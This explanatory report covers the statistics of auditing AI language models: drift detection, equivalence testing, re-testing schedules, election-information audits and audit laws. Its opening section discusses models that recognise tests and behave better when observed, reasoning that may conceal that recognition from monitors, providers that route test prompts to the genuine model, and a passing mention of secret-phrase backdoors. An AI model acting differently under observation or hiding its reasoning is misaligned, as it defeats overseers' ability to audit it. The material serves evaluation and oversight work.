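Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should behave consistently whether or not it thinks someone is testing it. A model that behaves better when observed violates this principle, and an audit that only compares tests with other tests cannot detect the violation.

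Comparisons between generations of models are also uncertain. Jakkli and colleagues could not tell how much of the improvement from Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.6 came from training on the constitution, better training in general or evaluation awareness. Anthropic's report on Sonnet 5 has the same difficulty. The model followed the constitution more closely than Sonnet 4.6 but also mentioned being in a test significantly more often than earlier models.

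An outside auditor who discarded every transcript in which the model's written reasoning mentions a test might still keep some in which the model recognised one, because a model can do so without writing it down. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was among the best models it had tested at controlling what its reasoning contains, and took this as weak evidence that the model might be harder to monitor. The remaining transcripts would also be unrepresentative, since they would contain only the situations that looked most realistic.

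A better approach is to repeat peralice's experiment as part of every audit. The auditor runs two versions of each situation, telling the model in only one of them that it is being tested, and compares the failure rates. About 30 attempts at each version would usually be enough to detect a drop from 34% to 7%, but detecting a drop from 2% to 1% would take about 2,300. If telling the model makes no difference, it may be behaving consistently, or it may have recognised the test in both versions.

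An auditor can start from real conversations, with users' permission and without their names, and have the model write the next answer. The model is less likely to recognise this as a test, because the earlier text came from ordinary use. However, these conversations will rarely contain the unusual situations that Petri generates, and adding them by hand makes the test easier to recognise again.

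## Checking that the certified system is still the one in use

An audit describes a system as it was when the auditor tested it. Unlike a printed textbook, a language model can change after reviewers approve it. It usually runs on its provider's servers, where the provider can change the weights, number format, system prompt, safety filters or routing of requests without renaming the product. *Drift* is a change in a system's output distribution after the audit. Customers can't detect drift from a single new answer, because answers vary even when the system hasn't changed.

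### Changes behind an unchanged name

*Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) measured how well an audit holds up over a year. In September 2025, Facchini had four models decide how much to invest in a start-up, varying only the founder's name and university. A year later, Google and Mistral had retired their models, and the hosting company Together AI had withdrawn DeepSeek's from the service Facchini used. Only OpenAI still offered its model, a version of GPT-4.1 with a date in its name.

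Given the same prompts in both years, GPT-4.1 offered graduates of elite universities about €17,000 more than other founders in 2025 and about €13,000 more in 2026. An advantage for founders with French names disappeared. Taken together, the nine effects that Facchini measured changed by more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.005), although no single change passed the strictest test. The 2025 records also lack the model name that the service returned. Other models can change faster. Claude Fable 5.1's premium for elite graduates rose from about €37,000 to €71,000 in five weeks with the same settings.

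Some changes affect only how a provider runs a model. On July 1, 2026, Anthropic redeployed Claude Fable 5 with the same weights but a new safety filter. Other changes replace the model but keep its name. Since October 8, 2026, Google has sent requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash, a change it disclosed in a changelog.

None of the contracts Facchini examined guarantees a stable model. OpenAI and Mistral promise six months' notice before retiring a generally available model, but each gave only three months for the model in the study. New York City, by contrast, lets employers rely on a bias audit of a hiring tool for up to a year. *Silent Updates* (2026) warns that the system named in compliance documents may not be the one customers receive.

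### Model Equality Testing

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) proposes a way to check whether a commercial service has the same output distribution as a reference system, such as a published model that the auditor runs privately.

1. Put the same questions to both systems, with the same settings, and collect several answers to each. The main experiments used 25 unfinished passages from Wikipedia, with ten continuations of up to 50 tokens for each passage.
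2. Compare every pair of answers to the same question, and count the positions at which both have the same token.
3. Calculate the average similarity within the reference answers ($s_{RR}$), within the service's answers ($s_{SS}$) and between the two groups ($s_{RS}$). The distance, called the maximum mean discrepancy, is

$$d = s_{RR} + s_{SS} - 2\,s_{RS}$$

4. Draw two samples from the reference itself, calculate their distance, and repeat this 1,000 times. The p-value is the share of these distances that are at least as large as the real one. An auditor who can't get more reference answers can use a permutation test instead.

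Suppose the reference answers the chicken question with "fridge" nine times and "counter" once, while the service gives each answer five times. Pairs of reference answers match 80% of the time, pairs of service answers 44%, and pairs with one answer from each 50%. The distance is 0.80 + 0.44 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.24. A permutation test gives a p-value of 14%, so the auditor can't rule out chance, even though the service gave the bad answer five times as often. The full test can detect smaller changes because it combines many questions and many positions in each answer.

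With ten answers per question, the test had a median power of 77.4%, meaning it typically detected an altered model about three times in four. The alterations included lower numerical precision and watermarks, which are hidden statistical patterns in the text. The test was much worse at distinguishing 16-bit from 32-bit models. Another version of the test compares answers character by character, because commercial services often return text without marking the tokens. It detected an 8-bit version of Llama 3.1 8B only 7% of the time, barely above its false-alarm rate of 5%.

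In 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial services through which nine companies offered four Llama models. Eleven differed from the weights Meta had published. The results are weak evidence of what the companies serve today, but they showed that an outsider could find such differences cheaply. The Wikipedia test cost 14 cents on the most expensive service.

A system that differs from the certified one is not necessarily worse. On a set of programming problems, the distance between two services explained only about 39% of the variation in the gap between their accuracies.

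When a model is closed, the answers saved during the audit may be all the auditor has to compare later answers against. Collecting more answers than the audit needs is therefore worthwhile, because nobody can generate new ones from that model once the provider has replaced it.

### Cheaper alarms

Since 2024, researchers have made change detection cheap enough to run every hour. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send a service the single letter "x" and request one token, along with the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. They average these values over several requests and use a permutation test to compare the averages from two periods.

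Changes to a system are much easier to detect from the probabilities it assigns to words than from the words alone. If the chance of "fridge" fell from 66.5% to 64.5%, an auditor who saw only the words would need almost 9,000 answers from each version to have an 80% chance of noticing. With the probabilities, a few requests could be enough.

In tests on five small open models, this method could detect a single step of further training. Hourly checks would cost 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 for Model Equality Testing. The researchers tracked 189 services for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. No provider confirmed any of the changes. Only 23% of the services available through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned probabilities.

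In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) describe a later method that needs only the model's output text. It looks for prompts on which two tokens are tied for most likely, so that even a tiny change in the model can alter which one it outputs. They report that the method costs a thirtieth as much as existing ones, but their analysis concerns low temperatures, which customers of many leading models can no longer select.

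Other methods check whether a reseller is passing off a cheap model as an expensive one. *KBF* (2026), which identifies each model by the limits of its knowledge, detected all 155 substitutions in its tests and raised no false alarms on 16 unchanged services. With only 16 services, the result is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 17%.

A dishonest provider could also recognise the test prompts and send only those to the genuine model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) tries to reduce this risk. Test prompts that look like ordinary requests are harder to recognise. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes another risk, that a provider could randomly mix answers from the genuine model and a substitute.

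### Testing whether behaviour has changed

An alarm from the letter "x" tells a school district that something about its homework assistant has changed, but not whether pupils now get worse advice on food safety. To find out, the auditor has to grade answers from both versions. A simple sequential test works like the running score for a pass mark:

1. Start with a score of 1 and put each new question to both the certified version and the current one.
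2. Multiply the score by 1.3 if only the current version fails, and by 0.7 if only the certified version fails. Otherwise leave it unchanged.
3. Raise an alarm if the score reaches 20.

If both versions have the same failure rate, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%. If the failure rate has risen from 1% to 3%, the alarm comes after about 700 questions on average.

Richter, He and colleagues (2024) developed a more flexible version of this idea in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*. A small neural network learns from earlier answers how large each multiplier should be, and the test can use graded scores, such as how toxic a text is. The auditor can also set a tolerance so that small changes don't raise an alarm. In one experiment, the researchers set the tolerance to the shift in toxicity that different sampling settings had produced in the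 original model.

To evaluate a test for detecting changes to a model, researchers removed the safety training from three small models in stages and compared each stage with the original. With up to 2,000 answers, the test detected even the least altered versions of Llama 3 8B almost 80% of the time, with a false-alarm rate below 5%. The test is not designed to find isolated changes, such as a backdoor that makes the model misbehave only when a prompt contains a secret phrase.

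### Finding no change and showing that any change is small

Suppose the auditor puts 100 questions to both versions. The certified version alone fails on two of them, and the new version alone fails on five. A standard test finds no significant difference (p = 0.45), but the 90% confidence interval for the change in the failure rate runs from about −1 to +7 percentage points, so the new version could be much worse. With fewer questions, the auditor would be even less likely to find a difference, so a carelessly small test would make almost any update look safe.

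To show that a change is small, the auditor has to state beforehand the largest acceptable difference, called the margin. An *equivalence test* passes only if the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies within the margin, for example between −2 and +2 points. The test requires evidence that the change is small, so too little data leads to a failure instead of a pass.

In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) applied this test to models that developers had compressed, mostly by storing the weights with fewer digits. None of the 16 published claims of equivalence in Singh's audit stated a margin in advance.

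Singh also compared original and compressed models question by question in 1,707 sets of published results. The average score changed by a median of 2.2 points, but the result changed on a median of 12% of questions. Gains and losses mostly cancelled out. In 145 comparisons the two scores were identical, yet in 128 of these the models got different questions right. In the most extreme case, with 198 questions, 34 correct answers became wrong and 34 wrong ones became correct.

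The number of questions an equivalence test needs depends on this disagreement. If $c$ is the share of questions whose result differs between the versions and $m$ is the margin, Singh's formula is

$$n = \left(\frac{(1.645 + 0.842)\sqrt{c}}{m}\right)^2$$

This formula gives two versions with the same true average only about a 60% chance of passing, not the 80% Singh intends, because the interval can cross the margin on either side. Replacing 0.842 with 1.282 raises the chance to 80%. The table shows both results for a margin of 2 points.

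| Test set | Questions whose result changed (median) | Singh's requirement | Corrected requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA, difficult science questions | 4.8% | 749 | about 1,040 |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 7.7% | 1,184 | about 1,640 |
| MMLU, academic subjects | 14.0% | 2,164 | about 3,000 |
| All 1,707 comparisons | 12.0% | 1,855 | about 2,570 |

A margin of 1 point requires four times as many questions, or 7,420 by Singh's formula and about 10,280 with the correction. These figures also assume that the true difference is zero, so comparing two versions that differ slightly requires more questions.

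If a system fails at random on 10% of its answers to every question, two runs will disagree on 18% of the questions even without an update. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) therefore begins with a null test, which compares two samples from an unchanged model to measure how much they differ by chance.

Kaplan's main experiment also shows that a finding of equivalence can hold with one setting and fail with another. Kaplan trained a small reasoning model, Qwen3.5-9B, on medical advice, three-quarters of it subtly harmful, and compared it with a copy trained only on good advice. The test measured how often each model turned down resources or influence it didn't need. With reasoning switched on, the first model did so 1.2 points less often (95% interval −3.2 to +1.4), so it would have passed an equivalence test with a margin of 5 points.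 With reasoning switched off, it did so 30 points less often.

Because gains and losses can cancel out, an auditor who promised a limit for every question has to test every question again.

If the certificate states only an upper limit on the average failure rate, the auditor can repeat the original pass-mark test on the new version instead of running an equivalence test. Equivalence tests are more useful when repeating the whole audit would be expensive, as with an audit of 205 tenets.

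### A re-testing schedule

Facchini recommends that a change to the model should trigger a new audit, whatever the date. This works for changes that the provider announces, but the ones it doesn't announce require regular tests as well. A schedule for the homework assistant might look like this:

| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| A new model, further training, or a redirect to another model | Full audit |
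| A new system prompt, tool, safety filter or reasoning setting | Full audit of the behaviour it could affect, short comparison for the rest |
| New hardware, number format or batching | Short comparison |
| An alarm without an announced change | Short comparison, then a full audit if behaviour has changed |
| No known change | Automatic change check every day, small behaviour test every week, full audit every year |

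*RADE* (2026) recommends testing each update with both a fixed set of questions and a fresh one. The fixed set allows a direct comparison with the saved answers, and the fresh set can reveal problems that the old questions miss. A short comparison could use several hundred questions from each set and an equivalence margin chosen in advance, though a margin as narrow as 2 points may need a few thousand.

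Weekly tests need a stricter threshold than a single test. At the usual 5%, an assistant that never changes has a 93% chance of causing at least one false alarm in 52 weeks. Chauvin and Le Merrer's hourly checks involved about 375,000 comparisons, so a 5% threshold would have produced almost 19,000 false alarms. They reported a change only when the difference was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average.

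The pass-mark test also works poorly as a weekly alarm, because an assistant that fails only 0.1% of the time would fall short of the required 299 clean answers about 13 times a year.

The auditor could divide the 5% among the 52 tests, giving each a threshold of about 0.1%. Alternatively, the auditor could follow every alarm with a second test on new answers, using a threshold of 1%. Both tests would then give a false alarm in one week in 2,000, so this would happen in 2.6% of years. If each test has an 80% chance of detecting a real change, the pair will detect it in 64% of weeks and has a 95% chance of detecting a lasting change within three weeks. The two tests should use different saved answers from the certified version, because an unrepresentative set could trigger false alarms in both.

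A sequential test limits the false-alarm rate for as long as it runs, but it can become slow to detect a change. Suppose the auditor uses the simple score on 200 questions a week, and both versions fail 1% of the time. After a year without a change, the score will typically be below 0.0001. If the failure rate then rises to 3%, the alarm will take about 15 weeks instead of four. The auditor can avoid this delay by restarting the score every quarter and raising the threshold from 20 to 80, which keeps the total risk of a false alarm at 5% a year.

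The grader can drift as well. *MOSS* (2026), a system for monitoring search results, records which AI model graded each run, because that model's provider may also change it without notice. A small change in scoring can matter more than a change in the model. When Singh changed only the rule for extracting final answers from the same model-written text, the model's score on GSM8K rose from 23.2% to 56.6%. The auditor should therefore have the current grader judge the saved answers again, mixed with the new ones. If it now fails answers that it passed during the audit, the assistant may not have changed.

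## Judging a published audit or certificate

Few of the people who rely on an audit ever see the answers behind it. A school district choosing a homework assistant gets a certificate, or a report with a percentage in it, and has to decide how far to trust it. Seven questions expose most of the weaknesses:

1. Which system did the auditors test, and through which interface?
2. Which questions did they ask, and how did they choose them?
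3. How many wordings of each question did they use, and how often did they repeat each one?
4. Who graded the answers, and how often did the graders make mistakes?
5. What is the confidence interval, and which kinds of variation does it cover?
6. What did the auditors decide before they saw any results?
7. What would make the result lapse?

The sixth question is whether the auditors set the standard, the number of answers, the pass mark and the rules for leaving answers out before seeing any results. Auditors who chose any of these afterwards may have picked the option that looked best, even without meaning to. If a report leaves one of the seven questions unanswered, it is safest to assume the least favourable plausible answer, such as that the auditors used one wording and no repeats.

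### Two audits of election information

Several groups audited chatbots before the US midterm elections of November 2026. Voting rules are a good subject for an audit because most questions have an official answer and a wrong answer can make someone lose their vote.

*Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), a study for the non-profit research organisation Institute for Strategic Dialogue, collected 2,400 answers from six models. Of the English answers to ordinary voting questions, 29% were incomplete, outdated or inaccurate. Innovating for the Public Good, a non-profit, and Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, give interim results from a much larger collection, which the firm Dewey Digital carried out for the non-profit. In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about voting logistics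 were wrong or outdated.

| | de la Fuente and colleagues | Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | Mid-June 2026 | From July 24, with interim results in October 2026 |
| Systems | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.3, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Muse Spark | ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two AI features of Google Search |
| Interface | Developer interface with web search for five models, Meta's chatbot by hand for Muse Spark | For Claude, partly the developer interface |
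| Places | Ten states, chosen partly for recent rule changes and disputes | 63 close races |
| Questions | For each state, 15 on voting rules and 5 built on disputed claims | Common Google search suggestions about candidates, races and voting rules |
| Answers | 2,400 | 151,872, but the 13.9% comes from a smaller sample |
| Wordings | One in English, one in Spanish | The exact search phrase, with some questions also in Spanish |
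| Repeats | None | Collection on most days |
| Graders | Seven analysts after screening by an AI model; an AI model for disputed claims | Not in the announcement |
| Interval | None in the main text | None in the announcement |

In November 2026 NPR reported that Anthropic had objected to the nonprofit's result because part of the test used the developer interface, through which other companies' software sends requests (*AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*). Anthropic said some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive there. The nonprofit replied that it had got comparable results on the web interface.

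The objection is reasonable because most voters use the app, and de la Fuente and colleagues list the same weakness in their own study. But "comparable" has to be defined as a maximum difference in failure rates. For example, if Claude fails on a third of the questions, an auditor needs about 1,500 independent answers from each interface to have an 80% chance of showing that the two failure rates are within 5 percentage points of each other. The result for the developer interface still matters to anyone who uses a product built on it.

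Even in the app, two voters may get different answers. States United's *AI and Elections* describes an early 2026 test that collected 402 answers under three conditions, one of which was a Google account with a history of browsing sites sceptical of elections. A research team studying chatbots' election answers thinks it is too early for firm conclusions about bias or accuracy, and is still developing ways to analyse its data rigorously, according to Hsu's *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User*.

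One of the two larger audits consulted current and former election officials for its questions, and the other used Google's search suggestions. Neither took questions from chatbot users, who may write differently. The companies hold the records that would show what people actually ask. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that in one recent week, 0.51% of US conversations in its consumer app were about elections or voting. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) puts the share at more than 5% by Election Day. Most people wanted information, but in judicial races and ballot measures they were much more likely to ask for help deciding how to vote. The nonprofit's test covered races for Congress and governor, and the other study covered procedures and disputed claims, so neither error rate applies to that kind of advice.

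An audit's results can depend more on which questions it asks than on which models it tests. Utah asks mail voters for a four-digit identification number, but officials can check the signature instead if the number is missing. When de la Fuente and colleagues asked about this rule directly, 10 of 12 answers mentioned the signature check, compared with only 4 of 36 when they asked three broader questions about voting by mail. They asked each question only once in each language, the same weakness as in the audit of models against their constitutions. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025) used a more thorough design, putting 573 questions in 22 variations, or 12,606 prompts, to 12 models on a near-daily schedule.

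### What counted as wrong

Published failure rates for chatbot answers about the midterms vary widely. Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner found that 5.9% of the answers about voting logistics could mislead a voter. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a study by Forum AI in which 90% of answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. Nearly 36% of the answers contained a factual error. Most of the gap between 36% and 90% comes from how broadly Forum AI defined failure.

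The similarity between two of the figures for Claude is probably a coincidence rather than confirmation of either. Sonnet 4.6 fell short on 36% of the English voting questions in June, and Claude was wrong or outdated in one answer in three in October. The 36% includes answers that were correct but incomplete, while the October figure apparently doesn't. The tests also used different questions and may not have used the same version of Claude.

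The June study's categories are also hard to distinguish. De la Fuente and colleagues conclude that 12% of English answers, those that were outdated or inaccurate, could meaningfully mislead users and affect their ability to vote. But their grading guide defines an incomplete answer as one that could lead to a rejected ballot, a missed deadline or being turned away at the polls. By that definition, the 16% of answers graded incomplete could also affect users' ability to vote, and the share of harmful answers would be closer to 28%.

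Refusals can also distort a comparison. In the nonprofit's test, 14% of English voting questions and 32% of the same questions in Spanish produced a refusal, an error or no answer. A reader needs to know whether the error rate counts those questions as acceptable, as failures or not at all.

For the voting questions, de la Fuente and colleagues wrote out complete answers from official sources before grading anything, which is good practice. Analysts later regraded 300 answers, but the description of the method omits how often they agreed. They also checked the 25 state-question pairs where the English and Spanish grades differed most. This check mostly catches mistakes that exaggerated the difference between the languages, so the remaining gap is more believable.

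The grading was weaker for answers about disputed claims. An AI model graded all 600, and people checked 5%, or about 30. Even if the grader had got all 30 right, its error rate could have been as high as 10%. That uncertainty hardly affects the main finding, that the models refuted about 90% of false or misleading claims, but it does affect rare results. The models affirmed a claim in 4 of 300 English answers and 7 of 300 Spanish ones, a difference that would often arise by chance even with a perfect grader.

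An official-looking source can also be wrong. On October 20, a firm called Wedgewood Polls admitted fabricating survey data. *FAKE POLLS, MISLEADING AI ANSWERS* (Innovating for the Public Good, 2026) reports that the organization then searched its collection and found 869 answers that quoted the firm's polls. The New York Times and other publishers of polling averages had used the firm's numbers. A grader who checked one of these answers against such an average on October 19 would have marked it correct.

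### Which comparisons the samples support

Each model in the June study answered 150 voting questions in English. The intervals in this table come from Wilson's method and treat the questions as a random sample of similar questions.

| Model | Accurate and complete | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 89% | 83% to 93% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 84% | 77% to 89% |
| Grok 4.3 | 66% | 58% to 73% |
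| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64% | 56% to 71% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 63% | 55% to 71% |
| Muse Spark | 61% | 53% to 69% |

The real uncertainty is larger, because seven of the 15 questions were the same in every state. If the results for different states' versions of a question had a correlation of 0.3, the 150 answers would carry about as much information as 66 independent ones, and the intervals would be about 50% wider. Gemini's 18-point lead over Grok would still be hard to explain by chance (p ≈ 0.01). The study therefore supports the claim that GPT-5.5 and Gemini did better on these questions than Grok, Sonnet and DeepSeek. Muse Spark probably belongs with the weaker group, but de la Fuente and colleagues tested it by hand through a different interface and warn against comparing it directly with the other models.

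GPT-5.5's lead over Gemini is only eight answers. Both models got the same questions, so the strength of this evidence depends on how many questions they both got wrong. The lead would be significant at the 5% level only if Gemini also failed at least 14 of the 16 questions GPT-5.5 got wrong. Researchers can request the full data to check this. The bottom four models can't be meaningfully ranked, since only seven answers separate the first from the last.

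The gap between languages is much better established. Across all six models, 71% of English answers were accurate and complete, compared with 55% of Spanish ones. Even if the six models' answers to each question counted as a single answer, a gap this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. The gap may partly reflect the translation, because each question had only one Spanish version. For GPT-5.5 alone, the drop was 11 answers in 150, and the published figures can't rule out chance.

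Comparisons between states are less reliable than they look. De la Fuente and colleagues found that 7% of answers about Georgia were outdated or inaccurate, compared with 28% for Ohio, but they wrote eight of each state's 15 questions specially for that state, so Ohio's questions may have been harder. Each model's result in a state also seems to rest on just 30 answers, 15 in each language. The lowest score in Ohio was 30%, with an exact confidence interval of 15% to 49%. The researchers warn against treating the overall rate as a national estimate because they deliberately picked states with changing or disputed rules.

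Some findings are useful without an interval because they identify specific mistakes that the companies can correct, whatever the true failure rate is. Each of the six models answered, in at least one language, that a missing or wrong date on the envelope could by itself get a Pennsylvania voter's mail ballot rejected, although a court had ruled otherwise in 2025. Five of the six gave Arizona voters an outdated deadline for fixing a signature problem.

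The nonprofit's announcement omits the size of the October sample. It gives a failure rate of one in three for Claude, one in four for Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. If the graders read 30 answers from each service, Claude's confidence interval would run from 17% to 53%, and the difference from ChatGPT could be due to chance (p = 0.06). With 300 answers from each, the interval would be about 28% to 39%, and the difference would be clear. The total of 151,872 answers can't be used as the sample size, because nobody has graded most of them for this purpose. By October 20 the total amounted to about four answers a day for each race and service, so many were probably answers to repeated questions.

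### How quickly the results went out of date

de la Fuente and colleagues collected their answers in June and published in September. In October, as The News International's *Anthropic to add official US voting information to Claude ahead of midterms* (2026) reported, Anthropic announced that it would connect Claude to a database of voting information from the nonprofit Democracy Works. That changes the system under test in exactly the area the June audit covered. The old result for Sonnet 4.6 remains a fact about June, but a voter in November could not rely on it in either direction.

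The correct answers also go out of date. Arizona's current deadline for fixing a signature comes from a law that covers only elections from 2024 to 2026. Unless the state acts, the answer that was wrong this year could be right in 2027, and an auditor who reuses the old answer key would then mark a correct answer wrong.

If the new database cut Claude's failure rate from 33% to 14%, an audit would have needed only about 80 independent answers from before the change and 80 from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement.

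### What laws and proposals ask for

The election audits were voluntary. Illinois is the first US state to require outside audits of the companies that build the most powerful models, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The governor signed the law, SB 315, in July 2026. The audit requirement begins on January 1, 2028, and fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

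The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the engrossed version that the Senate sent to the House, applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million whose models took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train. Each developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, such as a model helping to cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries in a single incident. Every year, an independent auditor checks whether the developer has met the law's requirements, which include following its own framework.

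The auditor's report must state whether the company substantially complied, describe any material deviations and assess the company's internal controls. It must also explain the audit's method and what information the auditor reviewed. The lead auditor signs the report to certify the results. The auditor and the company must not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee must not depend on the outcome. The company must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

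None of this sets a sample size, a number of repeats or a confidence interval. The audit clause refers to generally accepted auditing standards and best practices, which could supply these numbers once the profession agrees on them. For now, a company could pass by asking 50 test questions if that is the number its framework calls for.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that outside auditors examine leading AI companies as whole organisations, as well as their models. It defines four AI Assurance Levels, which range from an audit of a system over a limited period to continuous checking that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. The levels describe how much the auditor can see and how much they must take on trust. They don't specify how many questions to ask, how often to repeat them or how narrow the interval around an estimated failure rate should be, so two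 audits at the same level could give very different evidence about how often a model fails.

NIST's AI 800-2, a guide to automated benchmark tests published in draft in January 2026, matches the seven questions more closely. It recommends that evaluators calculate the statistical uncertainty of their results, share details of their tests and limit their claims to what the evidence supports. The guide is voluntary, and evaluators decide how many questions to use and how many times to repeat them. China's standard for chatbots, by contrast, sets a pass mark and a minimum number of questions.

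### Reviewing the process or the answers

The Illinois audit mainly examines what a company does. This is reasonable because the law is about disasters, which are too rare to measure by testing a model's answers. An auditor can still find out whether the company looked for dangerous abilities before release, who had the power to stop a launch and what happened when a test went badly.

An audit of one version's answers may no longer apply after the next update, but a finding that the company tests every update properly remains useful as long as the company keeps doing so. Someone with access to internal records can also find out what an outsider can't, such as how many attempts came before a pass, which answers the company left out and whether the test questions were in the training data.

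Another advantage is that policies, test records and minutes are fixed texts, so an auditor can read them in full and sign a statement about them.

A company can follow every step of its process and still release a system that behaves badly. A process auditor visiting Anthropic in October would have found written election safeguards and an agreement with a respected supplier of voting data. In that month's election tests, one in three of Claude's answers was wrong or outdated. Some of those answers may predate the new data, and some came from the developer interface, but the auditor could not have learned the failure rate under any of these conditions by reading the agreement. Good procedures make a low failure rate more likely, but an auditor has to check the answers to find out whether the company has achieved it.

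Process review also relies on the company's idea of what to test. If the company's framework doesn't cover questions in Spanish, an auditor who checks compliance with that framework has no reason to ask any.

An auditor inside the company could combine the two methods. Suppose the company's records show a failure rate of 1% on a large set of questions. The auditor draws 300 of them at random, puts them to the current system and has independent graders judge the answers. If 12 fail, the system's failure rate as judged by those graders is almost certainly above 1%, since a true rate of 1% would produce 12 or more failures in fewer than one in 10,000 such tests. The auditor can then use the records to find out whether the model changed, the company's grader was too lenient or someone left out bad results. The Illinois text gives auditors access to all "materials reasonably necessary" for their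 work, but it doesn't specify whether that includes running the model.
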